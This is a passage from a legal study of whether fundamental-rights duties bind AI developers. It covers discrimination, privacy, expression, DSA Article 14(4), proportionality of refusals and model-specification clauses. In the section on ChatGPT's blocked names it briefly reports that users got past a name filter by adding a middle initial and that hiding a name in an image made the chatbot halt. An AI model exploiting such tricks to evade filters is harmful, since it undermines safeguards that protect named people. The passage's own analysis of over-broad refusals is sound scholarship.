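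The judgment also limits which posts a network can remove. Wischmeyer (2023), in *Fundamental Rights Obligations of Private Platform Operators*, explains that Facebook needs an objective reason based on verifiable facts to remove a post. A ban on certain political views would fail this test because the network invites discussion of any subject. German courts still follow the judgment. In March 2026, Munich's higher regional court ordered a social network to restore three posts because its terms did not guarantee users a hearing (OLG München, *Mangels Anhörung unwirksame Löschung von Beiträgen in sozialen Netzwerken*).

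In *Google Spain*, Mario Costeja González complained as the subject of search results, not as a customer. Searches for his name returned newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property to pay social security debts. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2014) held Google responsible for its list of results even though others had published the pages. According to the Society for Computers and Law's article *Google Spain*, the court reasoned that a search engine adds to the effect of the original page. It must therefore comply with data protection law within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities".

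If Google refuses to remove a result, the person who asked can turn to a regulator or a court. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the ruling, that person's rights normally outweigh both Google's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page by searching for the person's name. The outcome can differ if the person has a role in public life.

### Four criteria

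These cases point to four criteria:

- **Opening a service to the public.** The stadium admitted anyone with a ticket, and Facebook invited posts on any subject.
- **Market power.** It mattered in both Facebook cases, but the stadium order treats a monopoly as only one possible source of a company's power over others.
- **Dependence.** The courts asked what exclusion would cost the person and whether there was a realistic alternative.
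- **Control over the outcome.** Google did not write the notices, but it decided what a search for the name would show.

The four criteria support different duties. Openness, market power and dependence are reasons to require a company to justify excluding someone. Control determines what the company can be expected to do for a third party harmed by its service. No court required all four criteria, and *Google Spain* did not depend on Google's market share.

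A popular chatbot clearly meets the first criterion, since almost anyone can open an account and ask about almost anything. Its market power is harder to assess. Facebook's 30 million users were more than a third of Germany's population, while ChatGPT's search feature reached just over a quarter of the EU's population each month in 2025. But Der III. Weg needed Facebook to reach other people, whereas a chatbot's user mostly wants something from the chatbot itself, which another chatbot can often provide.

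Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, similarly argues that the risk to rights is greatest when a service is important for taking part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. These conditions identify risks but are not a legal test, as Marciniak distinguishes a risk from a proven violation. They help explain why the German courts required reasons and a hearing, which address opacity and the lack of review without forcing the company to accept every customer or post.

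### Applying the criteria right by right

Developers offer models in three main ways. With a chatbot, the developer runs the whole service and deals with the user. With a programming interface (API), the developer runs the model on its own servers, but another company builds the product and deals with the user. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, change and run them without the developer knowing.

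**Non-discrimination** carries over to developers most easily. The CJEU has recognized direct effect for this right, and in *Egenberger* it did so without asking whether the employer dominated a market. The duty is also mainly negative, since a developer can stop its model from scoring people lower because of their ethnicity without providing a new service or publishing anyone's opinion. The stadium order left room for stricter duties under the German constitution's specific bans on discrimination, such as those based on sex or race.

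The Charter still applies only where EU law covers the situation. EU directives ban race and sex discrimination in services offered to the public, so a chatbot that gave worse service to users of one ethnic group would fall within their general scope. The directive behind *Egenberger*, which covers religion, age, disability and sexual orientation, applies only to work, so a Muslim user who got worse travel advice would need another rule of EU law that covers the situation before relying on the Charter.

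When a customer uses the model through an API, the claim against the developer is weaker because the customer chooses the task, the prompt and the cutoff. But if the bias comes from training, the developer has the most control over its source. A rejected job applicant has no contract with the developer, but *Google Spain* suggests that this alone does not rule out a duty. With an open-weight model, the developer cannot correct copies that others have downloaded, so any duty would have to concern what it could do before release, such as testing the model and disclosing known biases.

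*Google Spain* is the best precedent for claims about **privacy and reputation**. A chatbot that answers a question about a named person assembles a profile much as a search engine does, and the developer can filter the answer. The GDPR binds companies directly, so the claimant does not need the Charter to have direct effect. A false answer has no source page, so the developer is more clearly responsible for it, but it is also harder to remove than a link.

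A developer can also filter answers sent through an API, though it often processes the data on its customer's instructions. After publishing a model's weights, it can fix the next version but has no power over existing copies. If duties extend only as far as a company's powers and capabilities, a developer that has published weights owes less to a person whose address the model reveals than one that provides the model through an API. A company could then reduce its later duties by giving up control, which is an uncomfortable result. A court could avoid this result by asking what the developer could have done at the time of release.

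**Expression** covers two different claims. A user whose account the developer closes is in nearly the same position as the Facebook users, especially if the account holds years of work. It seems reasonable to ask the developer to give that user a reason and a chance to reply. A user who only wants an answer from the model has a much weaker claim. The Facebook judgments protected the users' own words, and under *Leander* the right to receive information mainly covers what others are willing to share. The football fan could not claim a general right to watch a match either.

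Unequal refusals are a stronger ground for complaint. If a chatbot open to all subjects writes campaign leaflets for one party but refuses to write them for another, the user can argue that the developer needs an objective reason, as Facebook would. A rule against helping anyone build a weapon has such a reason. But the Federal Court of Justice developed this test for the removal of people's posts, and a court would have to extend it significantly to cover a model's answers. A full hearing for every refusal would also be impractical when a model handles millions of requests. A clear notice that the model has refused, with a way to report mistakes, would serve much of the same purpose.

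The table compares how strong each claim against the developer would probably be.

| Claim | Chatbot | API | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Strong | Moderate; strongest for bias from training | Limited to steps before release |
| Blocking or correcting personal data | Strong | Moderate; the customer shares control | Weak for copies already downloaded |
| Reasons for closing an account | Moderate; stronger with market power | Weaker; the user's account is usually with the integrator | None, as no account is needed |
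| Getting an answer | Weak, unless refusals depend on viewpoint | Very weak; the integrator sets the product's purpose | Almost none |

### Article 14(4) of the Digital Services Act

Article 14(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to intermediary services, which transmit or store information for their users. When these services enforce restrictions in their terms, they must act diligently, objectively and proportionately, with "due regard" to the rights of everyone involved, including users' freedom of expression and other fundamental rights under the Charter.

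Mast and Ollig distinguish two readings of the article. It may be declaratory and only restate duties the Charter already imposes on companies, or it may be constitutive and create new duties, though only at the level of ordinary legislation. The difference matters most for freedom of expression, because the CJEU has not yet decided whether that right has direct effect between private parties.

If the article does create duties, Mast and Ollig see three possible versions. A service might only have to consider users' rights seriously before deciding. They warn that companies making decisions in bulk could reduce this to a stock sentence saying they had done so. A different duty would forbid a service from undermining the essence of a right, but it is unclear where the essence ends. The strictest version would bind a company just as the Charter binds a public authority, so a platform could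 remove only what a government could lawfully suppress. Mast and Ollig call this reading "quite absurd".

Wischmeyer, whose opinion a German civil liberties group commissioned, rejects the constitutive reading, arguing that ordinary legislation cannot decide whom the Charter binds and that any duty must therefore come from the Charter itself. Wischmeyer still expects much the same result as in the German Facebook cases, including the need for an objective reason. A company's social power would affect how a court balances the rights, but it would not be a precondition for the duty. The Munich court did not need to decide whether the German case law or the new Act now sets the standard, because the network's terms met neither.

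The two readings differ most for developers that the Digital Services Act does not cover. If Article 14(4) creates the duty, a developer that only sells API access or publishes weights probably doesn't have it, since it does not run an intermediary service in the usual sense. If the duty comes from the Charter, it could bind that developer too, provided that another EU law covers the situation.

Article 14(4) is hard to apply even to chatbots, because it covers restrictions on information that users provide. That description fits a prompt, an uploaded file or a publicly shared conversation better than it fits the model's answer. A user who loses an account over an uploaded document therefore has a better argument under the article than one whose question the model refuses. ChatGPT's designation under the Act depends on the separate question of whether a chatbot is an intermediary service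 at all.

### Arguments against binding developers

The simplest argument against binding the developer is competition. A chatbot's user can try a rival within minutes, whereas someone who leaves a social network leaves behind friends who stay there. This weakens any claim that the developer is bound because users depend on it. The argument is weaker for companies that have built their products around one model, and it doesn't apply to a job applicant who never chose the model. Marciniak adds that several competing models may rely on the same cloud provider or chip supplier, so the choice can be narrower than it looks. Competition also doesn't affect the duty not to discriminate, which applies to small companies too.

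A developer may also argue that a model's outputs are its own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent back two cases about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate posts, because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts under its own standards, and that a state cannot override those choices to make public debate more balanced. A law requiring chatbots to answer questions about both political parties with equal warmth would face the same objection.

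The comparison with a feed is incomplete because a developer does not choose each sentence its model writes. The majority in *Moody* left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether a company that leaves moderation to an AI tool is still expressing its own views.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. But she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on whether the output was speech.

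This argument protects a developer less under German law. The Bundestag paper quotes the Federal Court of Justice as accepting that Facebook exercises its own freedom of expression when it removes a post. The court still required Facebook to give the user notice and a chance to reply, because the company's right had to be balanced against other interests. Even in the United States, the argument is much stronger for an essay about abortion than for a score that decides who gets a job interview.

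The last objection is that it is hard to tell who controls a model in a long value chain. Integrators and deployers also shape what the model does, so the developer may not have caused the outcome. *Google Spain* partly answers this objection. The search engine was responsible for what it added, while the newspaper remained responsible for its page. By the same reasoning, a developer could be responsible for its training and filters but not for an employer's decision to reject everyone the model ranked below tenth.

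This objection also conflicts with the speech argument. The more a developer insists that its model's answers express its editorial choices, the harder it is to deny control over them. A detailed model specification supports both the developer's claim to be speaking and a claimant's case that the developer is responsible. The developer could still say that it chose the model's general style and values but not the particular false statement. That distinction seems fair when the error was neither intended nor foreseeable.

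### When a government shapes the outputs

Governments can also influence the outputs of private models. An executive order President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into the outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

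The order works through contracts. An agency that ends a contract because the model breaks the principles can charge the vendor for removing it. Vendors can partly satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. The order says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. But it names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma, and its examples of biased outputs all lean the same way politically. A developer that wants federal contracts could reasonably conclude that some political slants put those contracts at more risk than others.

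Under the US Constitution, the state is responsible for a private decision only if it coerces that decision or encourages it so strongly that the law must treat the choice as the state's. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), nursing homes had moved patients to cheaper care under a program that the state funded and regulated. The Supreme Court found no state action because the homes had made the medical judgments themselves.

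In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the National Rifle Association had plausibly alleged a First Amendment violation by claiming that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to drop it. An official may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it in order to suppress someone's views. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the court held that the government could not require groups receiving funds to fight HIV to adopt its view on prostitution. The government can set conditions on the work it pays for, but it cannot use the money to control what recipients say outside that work.

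When a developer sells an agency a special version of its model with a neutral system prompt, the government is mostly acting as a customer, and the public version remains the developer's own choice. If the developer also changes the public version because maintaining one model is cheaper, the order has influenced that decision, but this probably falls short of coercion. But if an official threatens to cancel unrelated contracts or open an investigation unless the public chatbot stops criticizing the president, the developer has a strong First Amendment claim of its own, and the chatbot's answers start to look like the government's choice.

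Users have a harder case to make because they must connect the pressure to the answers they received. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users blamed pressure from federal officials for restrictions on their posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating and had started before much of the contact with officials. A chatbot's user would face the same problem, since developers retrain their models often and for many reasons.

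If a European government ordered a developer to make its model hide lawful criticism, a user could bring a claim against the state without relying on horizontal effect, because the order itself would interfere with freedom of expression. Informal pressure is harder to prove in Europe too. Dated versions of the model's specification and the developer's correspondence with officials could show whether a rule changed before or after the government asked for the change.

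## Resolving conflicts between rights

When a government bans a demonstration, only the demonstrators hold a fundamental right. The government has to justify the ban, and if it can't, the demonstrators win. In a dispute between private parties, both sides hold rights, so a court that protects one side limits the other's rights. If the court dismisses the claim, the claimant's right remains limited. A dispute about a chatbot's answer often involves the rights of the user who wants the answer, the person it describes and the developer.

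### The developer's freedom to conduct a business

Article 16 of the EU Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business, which includes choosing what to sell and on what terms, and how to spend the company's money. In *TU and RE v Google LLC* (2022), a case about inaccurate search results, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to interpret data protection law in light of this freedom as well as the rights to privacy, data protection and freedom of expression.

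Article 16 is easier to limit than most Charter rights. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the court upheld an EU rule that required a broadcaster with exclusive football rights to give other channels access for short news reports, even though the broadcaster could charge them almost nothing. But a company doesn't have to do everything possible to protect other people's rights. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), the court rejected an order that would have made an internet provider monitor all its customers' traffic indefinitely and at its own expense, partly because the system might also have blocked lawful material. A developer can therefore object to a very costly or open-ended duty, but the mere fact that a safeguard costs money is a weak objection.

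Wischmeyer points out that Article 14(4) of the Digital Services Act explicitly mentions users' fundamental rights but not those of companies, though the German court weighed both in the Facebook cases.

### Proportionality from both sides

Under the proportionality test, a limit on a right must serve a legitimate aim, be suitable for achieving it, be necessary and strike a fair balance. A limit is unnecessary if a milder measure would work equally well.

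In a private dispute, a court has to apply these steps to both sides' rights. German courts do this through practical concordance, a method associated with Konrad Hesse. They limit each right only as far as the other requires, so that both keep as much effect as possible. In the stadium case, for example, the club could still ban a suspected troublemaker, but it had to investigate and hear him first. These duties placed little burden on the club and protected fans from arbitrary bans.

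The method works best when a change helps one side and does little harm to the other. When every option takes something important from somebody, the judge still has to decide which loss is worse.

### One decision for millions of requests

Unlike a judge, who decides one case after hearing both sides, a developer has to decide in advance, through training or a filter, for millions of requests from people it doesn't know. It can't tell whether someone who asks about a mayor's criminal record is a voter or a blackmailer, and the mayor has no chance to reply. The developer's position is closer to a legislature's, but the developer is unelected and may never publish its reasons.

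Necessity also becomes harder to judge, because any general rule will make mistakes. Suppose users send a million requests of some kind, and 1,000 of them would lead to a harmful answer. If the model refuses all million, it prevents 1,000 harmful answers but refuses 999,000 harmless requests. A narrower filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the others prevents 950 harmful answers and blocks 9,990 harmless requests.

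The narrower filter is milder but less effective, so strictly speaking the total refusal passes the necessity test. The developer must then argue at the last step that preventing 50 more harmful answers justifies refusing another 989,010 harmless requests, or almost 20,000 for each harmful answer. That may be right if the answers would help someone build a weapon that could kill thousands, but it is hard to accept if they would get someone's job title wrong.

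### Privacy against information: ChatGPT's blocked names

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five other names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. A hard-coded filter stopped the answer and ended the chat. The filter did not affect OpenAI's API.

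Hood, an Australian mayor, had reported bribery at a company owned by the country's central bank. According to Fortune (2023), ChatGPT claimed that he was among those found guilty of it. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Turley, a law professor, said ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against him. Scorza, an Italian data protection regulator, had publicized his requests to OpenAI about his personal data.

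Zittrain, also a law professor, had not asked for anything. In *The Words That Stop ChatGPT in Its Tracks* (2024), an essay that his research center at Harvard reprinted from The Atlantic, he writes that OpenAI told him it blocked a tiny number of names, either because of privacy requests or because the model kept making false statements about the person. It had apparently added his name after a spot check. A tool had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, OpenAI said, according to The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*

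Protecting people from false accusations is a legitimate aim, and the filter was at least partly suitable for achieving it. It blocked the exact name in ChatGPT, but users could get past it by adding Zittrain's middle initial, and it did not apply to businesses using the API.

It is more doubtful that the filter was necessary. Zittrain argues that models are so unpredictable that only a coarse filter can reliably remove a particular word. But OpenAI needed to stop a false accusation, and a name also appears in many harmless sentences. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. A second model could have checked whether an answer accused Hood of a crime and withheld only that claim. That check might not have been reliable enough in early 2023, when OpenAI made the filter as a patch. By late 2024 the filter was harder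 to defend, and OpenAI told Zittrain that something more refined was on its to-do list.

The final balance also weighs against the block. People who shared a blocked name lost part of the service and gained nothing. Voters couldn't ask about Hood, an elected mayor, and ChatGPT could no longer give the true account, in which he exposed the bribery. Turley told The New York Times that it can be chilling for academics to be falsely named and then "effectively erased". Outsiders could also exploit the filter. The engineer Riley Goodside showed that hiding Mayer's name in an image made ChatGPT stop without the user knowing why.

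OpenAI's main competing interest was probably in limiting its costs. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that blocking names may be the cheapest way to avoid nuisance legal threats, though it describes the approach as unsustainable. Article 16 gives that interest some weight, but probably not enough to justify a lasting block once a more precise filter is affordable.

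EU law sets a narrower rule for search results. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-460/20* (2022), a press release on *TU and RE*, describes a request by two managers of an investment group for Google to remove critical articles from the results for their names. They said the articles were inaccurate, and Google replied that it couldn't tell whether they were. The court held that people making such a request must show that a significant part of the information is manifestly inaccurate. They need only provide evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, and don't first need a court judgment against the publisher.

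If the person requesting removal shows that the information is obviously inaccurate, freedom of information no longer counts in favor of keeping the result, and Google must remove it. If the inaccuracy isn't obvious, Google can refuse, and the person can go to a regulator or a court. Google must warn users about such proceedings once it knows of them, but it doesn't have to investigate the facts itself. Advocate General Pitruzzella had proposed that a search engine make some checks when a valid claim is inconclusive. His approach seems more suitable for an AI developer, whose own model wrote the statement, than for a search engine that links to someone else's article.

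Under these rules, Hood's evidence would be a reason to remove the bribery claim, but not to remove everything else about him. The least restrictive measure would be to withhold the false claim, keep true statements and information about other people called Brian Hood available, tell the user that something is missing, and let both the user and Hood ask for a review.

A broader block would be easier to justify for someone like Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer, because he has no public role and the public would lose little. It would also be easier to justify if the model kept repeating the false claim despite narrower filters. If the facts are disputed, the model could note the dispute and leave the decision to a regulator or a court. The model should withhold a stalking victim's home address even if it is accurate.

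Context can also change the result. The Court of Justice requires courts to weigh the rights separately for thumbnail photos, which appear in search results without the article that explains them. *Federal Court of Justice rules on de-referencing of search listings and thumbnails* (Etteldorf, 2023) reports that when the case returned to Germany, the Federal Court of Justice did not require proof of inaccuracy for thumbnails. A one-sentence answer about an old accusation may be more like a thumbnail than an article, so a developer might have to add the outcome of the accusation even if the sentence is true.

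### Equality against privacy: sensitive data for finding bias

To find out whether a hiring tool rejects one ethnic group more often, a company needs to know the ethnicity of real applicants, which is sensitive data under EU law. The test can help protect applicants' right to non-discrimination, but collecting the data interferes with their right to data protection. Applicants who have experienced discrimination may have the most to gain from the test and also the most reason not to trust the company with their data.

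The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, calls detecting and correcting bias a "substantial public interest". The Act previously let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data for this purpose. The new Article 4a also covers deployers of those systems, as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For these additional companies, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, using the data must be strictly necessary, and the company must comply with the GDPR and meet six conditions:

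- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymization (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorized people have access, under strict controls that the company documents.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
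- The company's records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

Article 4a does not require the additional companies to look for bias. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies asked in January 2026 for a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. The amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The rules for high-risk hiring systems apply only from December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament. Recital 9 of the amending regulation says that providers should be able to use the data before then to prepare.

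The aim is legitimate, but collecting ethnicity data is suitable only if the sample is large enough to answer the question. An auditor needs about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the earlier gap between selection rates of 40% and 36%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An employer that asks 200 applicants about their ethnicity would probably interfere with their privacy and still not know whether the tool discriminates.

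Whether testing for discrimination requires sensitive data depends on the type of discrimination. A matched-pair audit with invented applicants needs no real person's sensitive data, but it reveals little about indirect discrimination. Testing whether a neutral rule disadvantages a particular group may therefore require sensitive data about real applicants. Guessing their ethnicity from their names isn't clearly less intrusive, because it creates sensitive data about people who disclosed none and misclassifies some of them.

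The ban on sharing also affects how companies can work together, because the employer has the applicants' data and the developer has the model. The employer can't send the developer its ethnicity records under Article 4a, but it can report how many people from each group the tool selected, if the totals don't identify anyone. Read literally, the ban may also make it hard to bring in an independent auditor.

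The least restrictive approach is to start with invented applicants. If that doesn't answer the question, the employer can ask a large enough sample of real applicants to volunteer their ethnicity. A team that plays no part in hiring should hold the answers, share only totals and delete the individual records afterwards. These safeguards make the balance much easier to defend, because applicants lose little privacy and the employer can find a practice that might otherwise exclude people for years.

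The result changes if a group is so small that even the totals identify its members, or if disclosing the trait could put someone in danger. Collecting the data would be unnecessary if the company could fix the problem without it, for example by dropping a requirement that has nothing to do with the job. The case for collecting it would be stronger if there were strong evidence of a gap that tests with invented applicants can't explain.

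### Protection from hatred against expression

Article 20 of the ICCPR requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012), a set of UN recommendations, sets a high threshold for criminal punishment based on six factors: the context, the speaker, the intent, the content and form of the speech, how widely it spreads and how likely it is to cause harm. A chatbot can assess the content and form of what it is about to write, but it often knows little about the other factors.

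Context can be decisive when rights conflict. In *Jersild v. Denmark* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights held that Denmark had violated a journalist's freedom of expression by convicting him after he broadcast an interview with young people who made racist remarks. He was reporting on their racism and did not intend to promote it. A filter that blocked racist remarks regardless of context would have blocked his program.

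Suppose a user asks for a leaflet urging neighbors to drive a minority family out of town. Refusing serves a legitimate aim and is suitable because it denies the user a persuasive text, even if they could write a worse one themselves. It is also necessary because no milder version would give the user what they want. The user loses very little that freedom of expression protects, so the final balance clearly favors refusal.

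The least restrictive measure is to omit the part that incites hatred or dehumanizes people, write the rest and tell the user what is missing, instead of refusing the whole request. For example, if a user wants a leaflet against a planned asylum center, the model can criticize the cost, the location or the lack of consultation, and leave out a sentence that compares asylum seekers to vermin.

The same approach helps with the model that wrote a harsh critique of Christianity but declined to write a blanket attack on Islam. Protection from hatred covers believers, not their doctrines, so the model should be willing to criticize the doctrines of both religions without dehumanizing the followers of either. Greater hostility toward a minority can justify more care with attacks on its members, but not shielding its beliefs from criticism.

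A stricter response is easier to justify if the user names a target, if violence has recently broken out, or if an AI agent will post the text publicly without human review. It is also easier to justify for a thousand messages tailored to different victims than for a single insult, because few people could write that many themselves. A historian or content moderator, however, may need the exact words of a hateful text. Users can lie about their profession, but the model can often reduce the risk by quoting the text within an analysis, which is useful for study and much less useful as propaganda.

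Closing the user's account is a more serious measure than refusing a request. Wischmeyer notes that a platform is likely to have an objective reason to act when a post affects other people's rights, but that its sanctions must be proportionate. On that view, a developer would normally refuse a first hateful request and close the account only after repeated or very serious misuse.

### Whether anyone can program a balance

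Critics of balancing say it is too vague to guide a judge, let alone a computer. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that no rational standard exists for weighing values against each other, so judges do it arbitrarily or out of habit. A developer can't test whether a model strikes "a fair balance" without first specifying what counts as fair, and two reviewers may grade the same answer differently.

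According to Alexy's theory, when a court decides that one right prevails over another in certain circumstances, those circumstances become the conditions of a rule, which the court can apply to similar cases without balancing the rights again. The judgment in C-460/20 created such a rule for search results that someone can show to be manifestly inaccurate.

Legislators can also turn a balance between rights into a rule. Since December 2, 2026, the amended AI Act has banned providers from marketing AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban applies if the system's purpose is to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards, so it can cover a general-purpose image tool. The European Union excludes cartoonish depictions and allows some medical uses. A developer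 can test whether a picture looks realistic and shows intimate parts, but checking whether the person consented is much harder, and deciding which safeguards are "reasonable" still takes judgment.

For cases that no rule covers, a developer can have the model give the narrower answer and tell the user what it left out. A human reviewer can handle complaints from users and from the people described, and the developer can record the decisions and turn recurring ones into rules. Zittrain wants a more public process for deciding how developers shape their models' answers, with an independent record of their choices. His center's Lumen database already keeps a similar record of legal demands to change Google's search results.

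Rules and procedures let other people see, test and challenge the original choice between rights, though they don't make it objective. A complaints procedure does little for someone who never learns what a chatbot told a stranger about them, so the developer also has to look for false statements itself. OpenAI apparently did this when it checked what ChatGPT wrote about Zittrain.

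## Turning rights duties into a model specification

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long documents about how their models should behave, and many of their rules determine in advance which right takes priority when rights conflict. OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. It groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Anthropic published its document, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a move away from training the model to follow a simple list.

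*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that OpenAI's document still consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue. Rules are easier to test because they specify the conduct they require or forbid. A description of good character may help more in unforeseen cases, but reviewers can more easily disagree about whether an answer lived up to it.

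### What the published specifications contain

OpenAI and Anthropic both rank instructions by source. In the October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, "root" rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Next come "system" rules, which only OpenAI can set, then instructions from the business customers that build on its models, then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate doesn't also have to ask for swearing. Mowshowitz compared this version with the current one and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* has a similar order, with Anthropic first, then business customers, then users.

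| Subject | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | No hateful content about protected groups; no customer or user can change this | No illegal discrimination against users; customers can't change this |
| Personal data | No private information about people; no customer or user can change this | No illegal privacy violations against users; customers can't change this |
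| Political views | Objective by default, which customers and users can change; nobody can unlock targeted manipulation | Balanced by default, which customers can change |
| Users' interests | Customers have broad latitude to restrict the model | Customers can restrict the model but not turn it against users |

OpenAI illustrates its rule on protected groups with two ads for a roommate in Brooklyn. If the user wants to add "no white people", the model should write the ad without that exclusion, but it should include "no parents" if asked. US federal housing law also protects families with children, so an ad that excludes parents could be unlawful. One federal appeals court has held that the law doesn't cover the choice of a roommate in a shared home, and on that reading neither ad would break it. OpenAI therefore distinguishes the two ads by its own list of groups, not by the statute. Under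 a separate fairness rule in the same version of the specification, the model should follow a customer's criteria only if they don't discriminate on protected traits.

The privacy rule covers private or sensitive information even if it is already online. The model may give a mayor's office number but not the mayor's personal cell phone number. Mowshowitz reports that when the 2026 version explains what root rules are for, it puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws" and less on physical harm, which he considers a bad change.

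According to Constantin, the current OpenAI model can take a political side when someone asks it to, but should otherwise approach political questions objectively. The 2025 version of the specification let the model write a persuasive speech for a candidate, but not a letter that exploits a particular neighbor's insecurities. It also covered a father who gives his age and family details and asks the model to persuade him to change his vote. The model should give him general arguments, not tailored ones, because otherwise people could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

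OpenAI justified giving its customers latitude by arguing that companies that restrict users too much will be less competitive. Competition may protect users, but it doesn't help a job applicant, who can't switch to another employer's software. Anthropic's firmest protections also concern users. Its seven absolute prohibitions include child sexual abuse material but not discrimination or other privacy violations, so an applicant depends mostly on the model's general ethical judgment. OpenAI's new value of care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This could cover the applicant, but it is too general to test.

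### From doctrine to clause

No court has required a developer to write a particular clause into a model specification, so deriving clauses from legal doctrine rests on argument rather than a legal requirement. It helps to start by asking whether a deployer could lawfully give an instruction that conflicts with the right in question.

If a right has direct effect against the deployer, the clause protecting it belongs at a level that no deployer or user can override, unless an exception applies. An employer can't escape the ban on discrimination by writing an exclusion into a system prompt, just as it can't by writing one into a job ad. Clauses based on duties that a statute imposes directly on companies belong at the same level. A privacy clause can be placed there because of the GDPR, although the CJEU has not recognized such direct effect for the Charter right itself.

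A high rank can cause problems when duties conflict, though. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, a model should default to inaction when two root rules conflict. If privacy conflicts with expression, inaction usually means a refusal, so the person who wants to speak or find something out would usually lose. The drafter should write exceptions into each clause that balance the rights involved, so that two absolute rules don't conflict.

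Under the doctrine of indirect effect, a German judge reads an open provision such as "good morals" in light of fundamental rights, and a model could read an unclear instruction the same way. If an employer asks a model to find candidates and "keep it local", the model should look for people who can get to work, not people born nearby. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's longer discussion of the letter and spirit of instructions, but that discussion is about what the person giving the instruction wants, while indirect effect would also require the model to consider the people the instruction affects. A judge can't use indirect effect to rewrite a clear statute, and a model likewise shouldn't use it to reinterpret a clear and lawful instruction.

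The stadium ban case, in which a company open to the public had to give reasons and a hearing, supports a duty to explain refusals and offer human review. OpenAI's 2025 rule on confidential information partly conflicts with this duty. Under the rule, the model should not reveal a customer's private instructions or confirm that they exist. It also must not quietly apply them in a way that misleads the user, unless the customer marks them as confidential. A duty to give reasons would require removing that exception when the model refuses a request. The customer could keep the wording secret, but the user would learn that a limit exists. Anthropic's constitution comes closer to meeting the duty, since Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't explain why.

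Positive obligations bind states, so they don't directly require anything of a developer. The reasoning behind them is still useful because it concerns people who can't protect themselves against another private party. When a user asks a chatbot about someone else, that person isn't there to object. This supports protecting third parties by default, though a deployer may change the default for a good reason. For instance, a hospital could let the model share a diagnosis within the team treating the patient.

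### A clause on discrimination

> When the model selects, ranks, scores or advises on people, it does not treat anyone worse because of their race, ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation, or a detail from which it infers one of these. If an instruction requires such treatment, the model leaves out the discriminatory criterion, applies the others and says so. No deployer or user can change this rule.

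The clause covers decisions and advice about people, including those outside the conversation. It needs exceptions for adjustments for disabled people, analysis of data to find bias, and requirements that the law allows, such as a women's refuge's requirement that its counselors be female. A model can't check whether an employer runs a refuge, so the developer could enable the last exception at the system level after the customer has given its reason, instead of letting anyone claim it in a prompt.

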